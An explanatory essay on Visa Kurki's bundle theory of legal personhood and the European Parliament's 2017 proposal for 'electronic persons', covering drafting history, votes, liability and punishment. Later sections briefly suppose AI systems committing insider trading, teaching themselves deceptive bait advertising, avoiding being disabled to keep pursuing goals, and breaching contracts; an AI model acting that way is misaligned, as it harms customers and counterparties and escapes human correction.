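# Visa Kurki's theory of legal personhood and the European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

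## What the European Parliament asked for in 2017

Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status for advanced robots. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider creating this status as one of several ways to deal with the harm robots cause. The EU has never created the status, and in 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea.

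Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, has a theory of legal personhood that bears on what it would mean in law to make a robot an electronic person and why one would do it. He breaks legal personhood into separable rights and duties, and distinguishes between the reasons for giving any of them to an AI system. Parliament's reason was compensation. It feared that when a robot injured a passer-by, courts might be unable to tell who had to pay.

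### Persons, liability and a request that binds nobody

A legal person is whoever or whatever the law treats as a person. Human beings are natural persons, while companies, associations and municipalities are artificial persons. A company has no body or feelings, but it can own a building, sign a contract, sue a supplier and owe money to someone its lorry runs over. The law has therefore long recognised non-human persons. The 2017 proposal was new because it suggested this status for machines, which the law treats as property.

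Civil liability is the duty to compensate another for harm, whereas criminal liability leads to punishment. Civil liability can arise from a broken contract or from an accident between strangers. Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that the defendant acted carelessly or on purpose. Under strict liability, the victim need only prove the damage and its cause, however careful the defendant was. EU law already had one strict liability regime that mattered for robots, the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which makes producers pay for harm from defective products.

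The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. Article 225 lets Parliament ask for a proposal, and the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. If the Commission had agreed, it would still have had to draft a directive, Parliament and the Council of national ministers would have had to agree on it, and each member state would have had to write it into national law before any robot could owe anyone compensation.

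Parliament's main request, in paragraph 65, was for a directive that would follow the recommendations in an annex. The annex's recommendations on liability include compulsory insurance and a back-up fund but do not mention electronic persons. Electronic persons appear in paragraph 59, among ideas for the Commission to examine in its impact assessment, the study of likely effects it carries out before proposing a law.

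### Why the ordinary rules might fail

Parliament gave its reasons in the recitals, the lettered statements that precede a resolution's numbered paragraphs. For example, a delivery robot that adjusts its driving based on experience might knock down a pedestrian. The owner is at fault if they had disabled its brakes, and the producer is liable if the factory had fitted a faulty sensor. Parliament worried about the case in which the owner wasn't careless and the robot had no defect when it left the factory, but it then learned to do something that nobody foresaw.

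The European Parliament began by defining autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control, which it called "purely technological". In recital AB it reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they are "simple tools in the hands of other actors" such as the manufacturer, the owner or the user. It therefore questioned whether the ordinary liability rules suffice where nobody can trace the cause of harm to a particular human. In recital AC it also questioned whether robots fit the existing legal categories or need a new one.

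Recitals AD and AE describe the law as it stood. A robot could not itself be liable, but a human could be if the harm was traceable to them and they could have foreseen and avoided it. Manufacturers, operators, owners and users could also be strictly liable, and the rules on defective products applied to robots as to other products. Recital AF concludes that these traditional rules will not suffice where a robot can make autonomous decisions, because they would not make it possible to identify who must pay compensation.

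In recital AG, Parliament extended the concern to contracts, since some machines can choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and decide whether to perform. In recital AH, it read the 1985 directive narrowly, as covering only manufacturing defects, and pointed out that the victim must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Recital AI concerns robots that learn from their own experience, each in its own way, which makes some of their behaviour unpredictable.

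The step from AD to AF looks like the weakest in the argument. Foresight matters when liability depends on fault, but not when the owner must pay for whatever the robot does, because the victim then needs only to find the owner. Parliament had acknowledged that strict liability was available. Its complaint about the 1985 directive is stronger, since it may be hard to prove a defect in a machine that has changed its own behaviour, but that complaint supports a better strict-liability rule at least as well as it supports a new kind of person. Parliament did not settle the matter, and in paragraph 53 it told the Commission to evaluate in depth both strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which places liability on the person able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects.

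These recitals do not address the robot's own interests, and Parliament did not suggest that a robot might suffer or deserve protection. In the published explanations of vote, Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian social democrat, called liability a central part of the report (European Parliament, 2017).

### The six options in paragraph 59

In paragraph 59 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider the implications of "all possible legal solutions" and gave six examples:

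- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out as they do for cars;
- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than pay for damage no insurance covers (the sentence breaks off before it names the further purpose);
- (c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into such a fund, or for those who jointly take out insurance;
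- (d) a choice between one fund for all smart autonomous robots and one for each category, and between a single fee and periodic contributions;
- (e) a registration number that links each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot can look up who contributes and what limits apply;
- (f) "in the long run", a specific legal status under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

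Options (a) to (e) keep the robot a thing in law and set up financial arrangements for the damage it causes. Only (f) would make the robot itself owe compensation. Option (f) also raises the possibility of "electronic personality" for cases where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. This is presumably meant to address the concern about contracts, though Parliament did not say what the personality would consist of in those cases.

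Parliament wanted the directive to deal with questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, and it placed electronic persons further off, "in the long run". It did not define "most sophisticated", but its proposed definition of a smart robot requires at least a minor physical support, so a program without a machine would fall outside it.

Two other paragraphs limit what (f) could do. In paragraph 56 Parliament said that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage", which ruled out for the time being the outcome described in (f). In paragraph 52 it said that, except in cases of damage to property, the future law should not restrict the type or extent of damages, or the forms of compensation, merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. A pedestrian whose leg is broken in a collision with a robot should be able to claim as much as one hit by a careless cyclist.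 Point (e) is consistent with this, since it mentions limits on a fund's liability only for property damage. But even a victim with a full claim would recover little from a defendant with no money, and (f) contains no rule about where an electronic person's money would come from.

### How the reference to rights disappeared

The text went through three versions. Its rapporteur, the member in charge of drafting, was Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg. She presented the first version as Delvaux (2016), *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*. After the Committee on Legal Affairs voted, she presented the second as Delvaux (2017), *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The full Parliament adopted the third.

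| Version | When the status would come | What an electronic person would have | Decisions and dealings with third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 31 May 2016 | No time given | "specific rights and obligations", among them the duty to make good damage | "applying electronic personality" |
| Committee report, 27 January 2017 | "in the long run" | Responsibility for making good damage | "possibly applying electronic personality" |
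| Resolution, 16 February 2017 | "in the long run" | Responsibility for making good damage | "possibly applying electronic personality" |

The committee therefore removed the mention of rights before the plenary saw the text. Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, lists the amendments that committee members proposed to the draft and dates them to 26 October 2016. Two of them (numbers 351 and 353) soften the point in other ways but still contain the phrase "specific rights and obligations". The phrase is missing from the report of 27 January 2017, so the committee dropped it between those dates, most likely when it voted on 12 January. After that vote, MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017) still quoted the draft's promise of rights, and readers may well have gone on believing that Parliament was about to vote on it.

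Neither the amendments on Parltrack nor the motion that the committee sent to the plenary includes an explanation of why the committee did this. In the draft, the compensation fund in point (b) was also to allow financial operations "in the interests of the robot", including investments, donations and payments to robots for their services. The committee cut that half of the sentence but kept the "not only" that went with it, so the adopted point (b) makes no sense. Members may have wanted to remove the suggestion that a robot could have earnings or assets of its own, but this is a guess from the pattern of the edits.

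The committee's other edit reversed a rule in paragraph 56. Under the draft, the greater a robot's autonomy, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be", and two amendments repeat this formula. In the adopted text, greater autonomy and longer training both increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer. One amendment would have gone further, always placing responsibility with a human "and never a robot". The final paragraph does not go that far, because it includes the qualification "at least at the present stage".

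The proposal would have given electronic persons a duty to pay damages, but it mentioned no rights. They could still have had some. Unless an insurer or a fund paid on their behalf, they would have had to be able to hold money to pay the damages.

### The votes

The committee approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Verdict. Sources differ on the plenary vote. *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in the European Parliament's legislative database, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions.

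The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the minutes for that day, records the vote on the whole resolution as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. The other figures are from a separate vote on part of recital AD, about whether to keep the word "strictly" in the phrase about strict liability. Somebody evidently copied the wrong line into the summary. The error matters a little, because a request under Article 225 needs a majority of all members, not just of those voting. With 751 seats, that meant 376 votes, 20 fewer than the resolution received.

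Members of the European Parliament voted separately on whether to delete point (f), the proposal for electronic persons, and kept it by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions. If fifteen members had changed sides, it would have been removed. Nearly all the Greens voted to delete it, as did most of the liberals and most of the conservative ECR group. Most social democrats, including Delvaux, voted to keep it, and the centre-right European People's Party split. In the same session, members rejected a point (g) on collective claims by consumers, which left (f) last in the list. They also voted separately on the words "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56, and kept them.

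Far more members agreed on the problem than on this remedy. Parliament passed recital AF, on the failure of the traditional rules, by 547 votes to 45. Members who voted to keep (f) were not necessarily enthusiastic about it. Michał Boni, a Polish member of the European People's Party, voted against deletion, though he had told the plenary the day before the vote that "this is not the time for strong regulation", according to the debate record of the European Parliament (2017). Members like Boni may have wanted only to have the Commission study the point.

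## Legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties

Whether the duty to pay damages in paragraph 59(f) would make a robot a legal person depends on what legal personhood is. Lawyers usually define a legal person as anything that holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls this the Orthodox View and argues against it. Under this view, a robot whose only duty was to pay one euro in damages would be as much a legal person as the pedestrian it had hit. Kurki thinks that personhood requires a large collection of rights and duties, and that a being can be a legal person to a greater or lesser degree.

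### The Orthodox View and the case against it

Kurki lists four main versions of the Orthodox View:

- **Rights-or-Duties View.** A legal person holds at least one right or bears at least one duty.
- **Rights-and-Duties View.** A legal person has both. A New York court took this line in 2014 when it refused to recognise a chimpanzee as a legal person, because chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Infants can't either, so on this version they are not legal persons.
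- **Capacity-for-Rights View.** A legal person is able in law to hold rights or duties, whether or not it has any yet. Law students in continental Europe often learn this as the definition.
- **Legal-Persons-as-Rights-and-Duties View.** The legal person is the set of rights and duties itself, and not the human being who has them. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen held this view.

Whether the Orthodox View gives the correct answers depends on what a right is. A claim-right corresponds to someone else's duty. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a claim-right to it. According to the will theory, Ali has this right because he can choose to demand the money or waive the debt. According to the interest theory, he has it because Maria's duty serves his interests.

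On the interest theory, animals already hold some legal rights, because animal welfare laws serve their interests by forbidding people to cause certain kinds of suffering. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War had similar protections, and they could appeal against criminal convictions, which is a right even on the will theory. Yet lawyers class both animals and these slaves as nonpersons. Kurki concludes that holding a right cannot be what makes something a legal person. Changing the theory of rights doesn't solve this problem, as Kurki had already pointed out in *Why Things Can Hold Rights* (2017). Foetuses have rights on the interest theory although lawyers do not usually count them as persons, and infants lack rights on the will theory although lawyers do count them as persons.

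A defender of the Orthodox View could reply that slaves were very limited legal persons, since courts could try them for crimes. But by the same reasoning a battery hen would be a legal person, and a lawyer could then infer almost nothing from the term about what its holder can do. Kurki's argument starts from beliefs about who is a legal person, and *Animals, slaves, and beyond* (Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu, 2021) examines the role of values in choosing those beliefs.

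Kurki also challenges the capacity version by imagining a woman, Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She has the capacity for rights in private law, but it would be odd to call her a legal person. To protect her, the legislature only has to make it a crime to kill her, and doesn't need to declare that she "can hold rights".

Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), a chapter of his book *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, applies the argument to robots. Kurki imagines that people come to believe humanoid household robots feel pain, and that the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty to them. Under the interest theory, the Act gives the robots rights if they matter for their own sake. Their owners could still sell them or switch them off, so Kurki doubts that they would be legal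 persons. They would probably be legal persons if nobody could own them and the law treated trying to shut one down as attempted homicide.

A Virginia statute gives delivery robots on pavements the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian. The philosopher David Gunkel takes this literally. Kurki suggests that the wording may just be a short way of applying pedestrian traffic rules to the robots, and notes that the statute gives rights even to bicycles. A driver who ran over one of these robots would presumably compensate its owner, not the robot.

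### The incidents of legal personhood

Kurki's alternative is the Bundle Theory, which he models on a common account of ownership. An owner can normally use a house, sell it and keep others out, but someone whose house is a protected building, and who may not demolish it, still owns it. Legal personhood likewise consists of separable elements, or incidents, and a legal person need not have them all. Kurki sorts them as follows:

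| Type | Group | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Substantive | Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity; capacity to benefit from special rights, such as those under a contract; capacity to own property; not being ownable |
| Passive | Remedies | Standing in court and before other officials; victim status in criminal law; capacity to suffer harm that the law recognises |
| Active | Legal competences | Capacity to administer the other incidents without a representative, for example by making contracts |
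| Active | Onerous legal personhood | Legal responsibility in criminal law, tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) and elsewhere |

An infant, whom Kurki calls Mari, has all the passive incidents. She can own a house, and if someone injures her, her representative can sue in her name. But she cannot sell the house herself, and no court will hold her responsible for damage she causes. Solveig, an ordinary adult, also has the active incidents, so she manages her own affairs and is legally responsible for what she does. Companies have most of the incidents, while animals have very few.

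On the Orthodox View, everything that is not a person is a thing. Kurki defines a thing as something that people can own, so a being may be neither a person nor a thing. Medieval outlaws in England and Sweden had lost their rights, but nobody could own them. A being may also be a person in some respects and a thing in others.

### What an entity needs in order to hold them

The incidents of legal personhood are made up of claim-rights, duties and competences. A competence is the power to change legal relations intentionally, for example by signing a contract. In *Voiko tekoäly olla oikeussubjekti?* ("Can an artificial intelligence be a legal person?"), Kurki (2018) asks what an AI would need in order to have each of these.

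The usual requirement for holding claim-rights is ultimate value, meaning value in itself and not for the sake of something else. A driver's duty not to scratch a parked car concerns the car, but the driver owes that duty to the owner. If an AI became able to feel pain and pleasure, people might owe duties to the AI itself. It could then be a purely passive legal person, like Mari, even if it could not manage its own affairs.

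An AI without ultimate value can still hold claim-rights by administering a purpose that humans have set. Kurki's 2019 chapter gives the example of a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. Its board members may not care about the manuscript, but as administrators they have an interest in nobody interfering with their work. An AI running the foundation would have the same interest while it held the post, and would lose its claim-rights if the foundation replaced it.

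Duties and competences depend on behaviour. Kurki borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining what something does by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. When a drinks machine takes a coin and gives nothing back, a mechanical fault is a better explanation than cheating. A sophisticated AI might be different. If it can take legal requirements into account when it acts, it can have duties, and if it negotiates contracts and normally keeps them, it can have competences. It need not be conscious, because its business partners only have to be able to rely on it. In 2018 Kurki believed that no existing AI met any of these conditions.

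Many writers reject such conditions and hold that a legislature can make anything a legal person, which Kurki calls the Anything-Goes View. Gunkel and Jordan Wales argue that an AI becomes a legal person as soon as a head of state, legislature or court decides that it is one. Kurki objects that Parliament could pass a law making the sip of coffee he took on 26 June 2022 a legal person, but it is hard to see what the law would mean. He had earlier used the example of a law allowing horses to sit on the supreme court. The law might be valid, but it would not enable horses to form opinions about how to interpret statutes.

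Raimo Siltala sees no obstacle to giving a sacred rock a guardian to speak for it. Kurki replies that this makes sense to priests who believe the rock has a will. An outside observer who does not share that belief can describe the same arrangement without calling the rock a legal person.

In *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, Banaś (2025) describes the opposing position, legalism, as the view that recognition by the relevant authority is enough to make something a legal person. Banaś also considers the nature of the holder secondary to a theory of legal personhood as such. The dispute has limited practical importance for a lawmaker. Kurki accepts that a law declaring a river to be a person can be valid, and a court would still have to apply it, but he disputes whether the river itself holds the rights. The same reasoning applies to a case Kurki did not discuss. If Parliament gave electronic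 personhood to a robot too simple to have duties, the law might still secure payment to the victim, but the duty to pay would really fall on whoever managed the robot's money.

### Legal platforms and the three dimensions

Kurki distinguishes two meanings of "legal person". It can mean an entity with a certain status, or the set of rights and duties that goes with that status, which he calls a legal platform. Suppose that Mary, a vet, sets up a one-person company for her practice. She now has two platforms, "Mary" and "Mary Inc.", but no second being has come into existence. The law's ability to create companies without limit makes the Anything-Goes View tempting, but it shows only that the law can create any number of platforms, not that it can attach one to anything whatever.

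According to Kurki, a platform has a name, and its contents are connected, so one bad loan to Mary Inc. can bankrupt the company and affect its debts to everyone else. A platform is also separate from other platforms, though often only to a degree. The company's creditors cannot normally take Mary's house, but Mary's own creditors can take the company, because she owns it. She can also sell Mary Inc. to someone else, but she cannot sell her own platform, which she has had since birth.

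Writers on AI and contracts usually ask whether the law should treat an AI as a tool, a representative or a legal person. Kurki thinks this conflates two questions, whose assets are at stake and whose act it is. For example, a teenager's savings may be entirely separate from her father's, although he has a say in how she spends them. Competences also come in degrees. In Finland, children of 12 can refuse to change their religious community, at 15 they can change it themselves with their custodians' written consent, and as adults they need nobody's consent.

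The 2019 chapter therefore had two dimensions, separateness and independency. In 2023 Kurki limited the second to competences and added a third for responsibility:

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S. Separateness** | Unity: the AI has no legal platform of its own | Partial separation: the AI controls a partly separate platform, which someone can revoke | Total separation: the platform is completely separate and nobody can revoke it |
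| **C. Independency of competences** | Assimilation: the AI's legal acts count as those of its owner or operator | Dependency: someone can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts afterwards | Independency: the AI exercises its competences without anyone's control |
| **R. Independency of responsibility** | Assimilation: whatever the AI does counts as done by its owner or operator | Partial responsibility: the AI answers for harm in some cases | Full responsibility: the AI answers for harm in virtually all cases |

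The dimensions are not fully independent. An AI cannot pay compensation unless it controls a platform with money in it, so some forms of responsibility require at least partial separation.

### From trading software to a company without members

Kurki's 2019 chapter works through several commercial arrangements, starting with the software that investment banks use to trade shares. The software makes most trades without human involvement, but in the bank's name and with the bank's money. The bank is bound even by a terrible trade, though it may be able to sue the software's designer. The software is therefore a mere tool (S1 and C1). It would presumably also be R1, but Kurki added that dimension after he discussed this example. If the bank could disown trades that exceeded the software's authority, the software would be a representative (C2).

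Suppose the bank puts an AI in charge of a subsidiary. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law already allows something like this, because the owners of a limited liability company can abolish its board and agree that the company will do whatever an algorithm determines. The bank would benefit because it would not be liable for the subsidiary's debts. Kurki classes this as S2. The arrangement is C2 if a board can cancel large trades afterwards, and C3 if the bank stays out of individual trades.

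On the Orthodox View, this AI would be a legal person. It could decide whether to sue over a debt or waive it, and it would have duties that the bank did not share. Kurki disagrees, and compares the subsidiary to the *peculium* of ancient Rome, a fund that a master let a slave manage. The slave could trade with it and make contracts. The master owned whatever the slave acquired, was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the value of the fund, and could take it back at any time. Receiving a *peculium* did not make a slave a free person. Kurki likewise sees the AI-run subsidiary as an extension of the bank's legal personhood, because the bank owns it and can end the arrangement at any time.

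Kurki counts ordinary companies as legal persons even though they have owners too, which is an obvious difficulty for his theory. He answers that a company with many members pursues a shared project, distinct from any one member's aims, and that no single member can normally end it. In his view, a one-person company is only an extra platform for its owner. His answer is consistent, but it implies that Mary Inc. is not a legal person in its own right, which few company lawyers would accept.

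Under a model US statute, a limited liability company may exist for up to 90 days without members, for instance after its only owner dies. Bayern argues that the founders can waive this limit in the company's agreement. A sole founder could then put an AI in charge and withdraw, leaving a company that runs indefinitely with no owner. Kurki treats the case as a thought experiment and does not vouch for the legal argument. He thinks the AI would be a legal person if the arrangement worked.

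The AI in this company may do exactly the same work as the one in the bank's subsidiary, but there is no longer an owner who can take the platform back. A slave who gained irrevocable control of a company in this way would also become a legal person, though a peculiar one, legally named "Mary Inc." and unable to marry. Kurki had earlier called the combination of S3 and full independence a fairly clear case of legal personhood, with a large grey area below it.

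In Kurki's theory, an AI would not need ultimate value to be a legal person. Kurki imagines an unpopular property tycoon who sets up AI Inc. to promote business in a district where he owns land, then withdraws because nobody will deal with him. A customer, Elisabeth, owes $5,000 to AI Inc. rather than to the tycoon. Even if a programming error led the AI to pursue something harmful to everyone, it would remain a legal person as long as the law enforced its contracts, since Elisabeth could owe the money to nobody else. Kurki adds that a legal system that allowed this would probably be making a moral mistake.

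It is unclear who owns the software. If the company owns it, the AI controls its own owner. If an outside developer owns it, the developer might be able to withdraw it or switch it off, and the AI would then be less free of human control than Bayern's scenario suggests.

### Objections and rival definitions

Kurki concedes that the Orthodox View is easier to explain and that it draws a clearer line between persons and nonpersons, because the Bundle Theory has no fixed number of incidents at which personhood begins. He also admits that the Orthodox View fits the vocabulary of continental lawyers, whose usual term for a legal person can also mean a "subject of rights". He proposes to keep both ideas by calling anything with rights or duties a legal subject and using "legal person" only for something with a large bundle of them. A robot under the Robot Welfare Act would be a subject of that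 Act without being a legal person.

In *Shaving Ockham* (2021), the legal scholar Raffael Fasel offers what he considers a simpler repair, defining a legal person as a holder of fundamental legal rights. These rights protect basic interests, do not easily give way to the interests of others, and come with standing to enforce them in court. Human beings have such rights, and companies have some, such as the right to property. Slaves lacked them, and animals generally still lack them. Fasel thus reaches the classifications Kurki wants without a table of incidents.

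Fasel also accuses Kurki of misreading two leading animal rights lawyers, Steven Wise and Gary Francione, as defenders of the Orthodox View. Both accept that welfare laws may give animals thin rights, but they demand fundamental rights. Wise even wrote that some criminal statutes had "already created legal claim-rights" for animals. Kurki's 2023 book mentions Fasel's definition as a simple way to meet some of his criticisms, but does not argue against it. The book still presents Wise as believing that animals must become legal persons before they can hold rights.

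Fasel seems right that the simpler definition handles Kurki's examples about animals and slaves. But the review is about animals and sets duties aside, while the main question with AI has often been who must pay. Fasel did not apply the definition to robots, but under it a robot with its own money might count as a legal person because of its right to property, as a company does. The definition would not settle whether anyone could cancel the robot's contracts or take the money back, which Kurki's dimensions do address.

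Fasel also doubts that there is a single bundle. In 2020 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court considered a citizens' initiative to give nonhuman primates fundamental rights, and found that the civil code's definition of a legal person did not govern public law. There may be several kinds of legal personhood with no feature in common. Kurki treats them together because the incidents depend on one another in practice. The capacity to own property, for instance, is of little use to someone who cannot defend it in court.

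In the review *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas* (2021), Siltala complains that Kurki never explains what the concept of legal personhood is for, and would rather look directly at the specific rights and duties that the law gives an entity. Kurki's 2023 book partly answers this complaint, though he does not present it as a reply to Siltala. A lawyer who knows that someone is a natural person can infer a whole package of rights and duties without checking each one, because the package for human beings is already settled. Nobody has settled one for electronic persons, so a legislature would have to decide on each right and duty separately. Siltala's advice therefore seems sound, at least for electronic persons.

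## Liability and rights as grounds for AI personhood

A legislature would need to know its purpose before it could decide which rights and duties to give an AI system. If it wanted accident victims to be compensated, the system would need a duty to pay damages and money to pay them with. Protecting a robot that could feel pain would instead require a law against hurting it, and the robot might never need money of its own.

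### Three contexts and two kinds of reason

In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki distinguishes three contexts in which AI personhood comes up, and different incidents of legal personhood are especially important in each. The ultimate-value context concerns whether an AI system matters for its own sake and so deserves fundamental protections. The responsibility context concerns who is legally responsible for the harm it causes. The commercial context concerns whether it may trade, make contracts and own things, perhaps including the copyright in pictures it has made.

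The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kurki discusses, divides the reasons for granting AI systems personhood into intrinsic reasons, where a system is entitled to the status because of what it is, and instrumental reasons, where the status serves a social purpose. Chesterman mentions two such purposes: having someone to blame when things go wrong and someone to reward when they go right.

Kurki considers the ultimate-value context close to what Chesterman means by intrinsic reasons, but finds both intrinsic and instrumental reasons in the contexts of responsibility and commerce. Someone might want to hold a robot responsible because it deserves this, or because being answerable would help it develop into a moral agent. Parents do something similar when they make a child pay for a broken window out of her pocket money. Likewise, an AI system might receive copyright because it has a moral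 right to recognition as the maker of its pictures, or because copyright encourages investment in such systems. Kurki notes that instrumental reasons are more common in both contexts.

Kurki's recent work on AI also concentrates on responsibility and commerce. His November 2023 talk, *Legal Personhood for AI systems*, applied the Bundle Theory to AI. He now leads a five-year project on agency in law, with €1.5 million from the European Research Council. In the University of Helsinki's *Defining legal agency*, he explains that the project's AI research concerns responsibility and whether an AI could one day make agreements on a person's behalf or trade independently on the stock exchange, rather than whether AI should have self-determination.

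### The liability argument

The argument for making AI systems liable has three premises:

1. AI systems sometimes cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold any human responsible.
2. The victims should still receive compensation.
3. Making the AI system itself liable would get them that compensation.

Kurki mentions AI liability as one possible solution among several, but he does not set out the argument in this form or endorse it.

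The first premise describes a responsibility gap. *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context* (Novelli, 2022) gives a hard case, in which software that trades in used cars teaches itself bait advertising, luring customers with bargains they cannot really get. Nobody told it to do this, and its programmers may have had no way to foresee it. Not every accident with a machine involves such a gap. In 1981 an industrial robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory killed a worker who had entered its safety zone to do maintenance and had failed to shut it down properly, which can be explained without a theory of machine autonomy.

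But the definition of a responsibility gap that Kurki quotes is about blame, which strict liability does not require. The dealer who used the software could therefore owe the customers compensation even if no one was to blame.

Novelli replies that strict liability also has drawbacks. If the manufacturer always pays, it may stop making the product, and users have less reason to be careful. If the user always pays, fewer people will buy the product and the manufacturer has less reason to improve it. The victim also has to prove what caused the harm, which is difficult if, say, a car swerved because a distant company had supplied it with faulty data. These are good reasons to think strict liability will sometimes work badly, but they don't show that nobody would be liable.

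The victim of an AI system has no human to sue for compensation if the system's principal, the person it acted for, no longer exists or cannot be found. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026), which argues for a limited form of AI personhood, calls such a system an "orphan AI", a term taken from researchers at Google DeepMind. Suing the system would compensate the victim only if someone had set money aside for it beforehand, and the law could require that deposit without making the system a person.

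Few people would reject the second premise, but the law does not compensate everyone harmed through nobody's fault. A walker injured by lightning, for example, has no one to sue. Robots are different because people choose to use them and profit from doing so. That is a good reason to compensate people injured by robots, but it is also a reason to make those who profit pay the compensation.

The third premise depends on the AI system having money. As Kurki points out, an AI system that has to pay compensation must also be able to own property and take part in transactions, so the responsibility context leads into the commercial one. Its owner or manufacturer would have to provide the money unless the system could earn some itself.

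Kurki mentions two other ways to deal with the gap, insurance and no-fault schemes. A no-fault scheme is a statutory fund that compensates people even when nobody was to blame. Either can compensate a pedestrian whose leg was broken by a robot while the robot remains a thing in law. The liability argument therefore needs the further premise that making the AI system liable would work better than either alternative.

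Novelli argues that if an AI system were a legal person, a victim would have a single defendant and would not have to work out which of many companies was at fault. Everyone involved in developing, making and using the system would contribute to its assets, and a public register would show how much it had. Unlike an ordinary insurance fund, the system could also invest the money and use the returns to reduce the contributions.

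Novelli concedes that if unforeseeable accidents are rare, an ordinary rule of strict liability might be enough. Much of the difficulty of proof would also remain, because humans would still be liable for their own negligence under this scheme, and someone would have to show that the failure came from the system and not from a programmer's mistake. A register and a fund do not require personhood, and Parliament's list includes both as separate options. Personhood would add the power for a system to manage its own money, which might be useful for trading software but is of little use to a delivery robot.

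### Could electronic persons shield their makers?

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that electronic persons could leave victims worse off. If the robot owes the damages, the people behind it may not have to pay them. Anyone with a risky business would then have a reason to run it through robots with very little money.

They compare this with the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to control the tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and could not pay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, found no rule that would make the member states pay instead. Courts can make the people behind a company answer for its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they rarely do, and a robot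 might have nobody behind it. The law can also imprison some human wrongdoers who have no money, but it has no comparable threat for a robot that cannot pay.

One reply is that companies already shield their owners from liability, and the law accepts this because it encourages investment. This reply is more convincing when the creditor is a bank than when it is a pedestrian injured by a robot. The bank can check a company's accounts and ask the owner for a guarantee before it lends, while the pedestrian has no chance to negotiate before the accident.

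Other replies change the arrangement so that personhood does not fully shield humans from liability. Novelli would keep humans liable for negligence and add compulsory insurance where the system's own assets might not be enough. Brensing would place each AI system in an operating company owned by a human-controlled holding company, which would bear ultimate liability. Kurki's category of partial responsibility is also compatible with such arrangements.

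These replies show that an AI system can be made liable without releasing anyone else from liability. But they protect the victim by ensuring that a solvent human, company or insurer can still be made to pay, and to the extent that this works, the victim has less need for the electronic person.

### Punishing an AI system

Paragraph 59(f) mentions only compensating for damage, but responsibility gaps can arise in criminal law too. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because the weapon cannot be punished. Kurki disagrees that AI systems are beyond punishment, and thinks whether they can be punished depends on the purpose of punishment.

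Punishment suits AI systems badly if its purpose is retribution, making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it. Peter Asaro has argued that robots probably cannot truly be punished because they cannot suffer. Kurki also assumes for his 2018 article that AI systems cannot suffer, but he thinks deterrence may work even better on them than on humans, since they may be able to calculate exactly whether a crime is worth committing.

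Kurki's example is an AI system that has legal personhood and trades shares, with instructions to maximize profit regardless of the law. It accidentally gets access to the internal databases of the company that created it. It can now buy the company's shares just before a product launch, which is insider trading. He suggests fining it a multiple of its illegal profit. With invented figures, suppose the trade would bring in €100,000 and the system estimates a one in four chance of being caught. If a fine is the only penalty, a €300,000 fine would cost it €75,000 on average, so the trade would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed €400,000, four times the profit, for the system to expect a loss.

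Sanctions could deter an AI system even if it felt no fear and owned no property. The law could threaten to disable it, and *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* explains that a system with a goal would avoid being disabled because it could then no longer achieve the goal. Other possible sanctions are reprogramming and "forced labour", which means using the system for a particular purpose.

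Kurki doubts that programmers could make it unnecessary to punish AI systems by building ones that never break the law, an approach he calls the "angelic ideal". Some programmers would ignore the ideal, and a system could make mistakes about what the law requires. Some breaches are even useful. In one of his examples, a family of twelve wants to book an entire small hotel, but four other guests already have a reservation. The owner cannot reach the four, so he moves them to a hotel across the road at a 30 per cent discount. He has broken a contract, but everybody is better off, and the creator of an AI hotel manager might want it to do the same.

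The legal scholar Mika Viljanen objects that nobody can trust an algorithm to follow legal rules if nobody understands how it works. Kurki thinks punishment could solve at least part of this problem. That seems optimistic, because a system that responds unpredictably to rules may respond just as unpredictably to a fine. Regulators would have to test whether the threat of a fine changed its behaviour.

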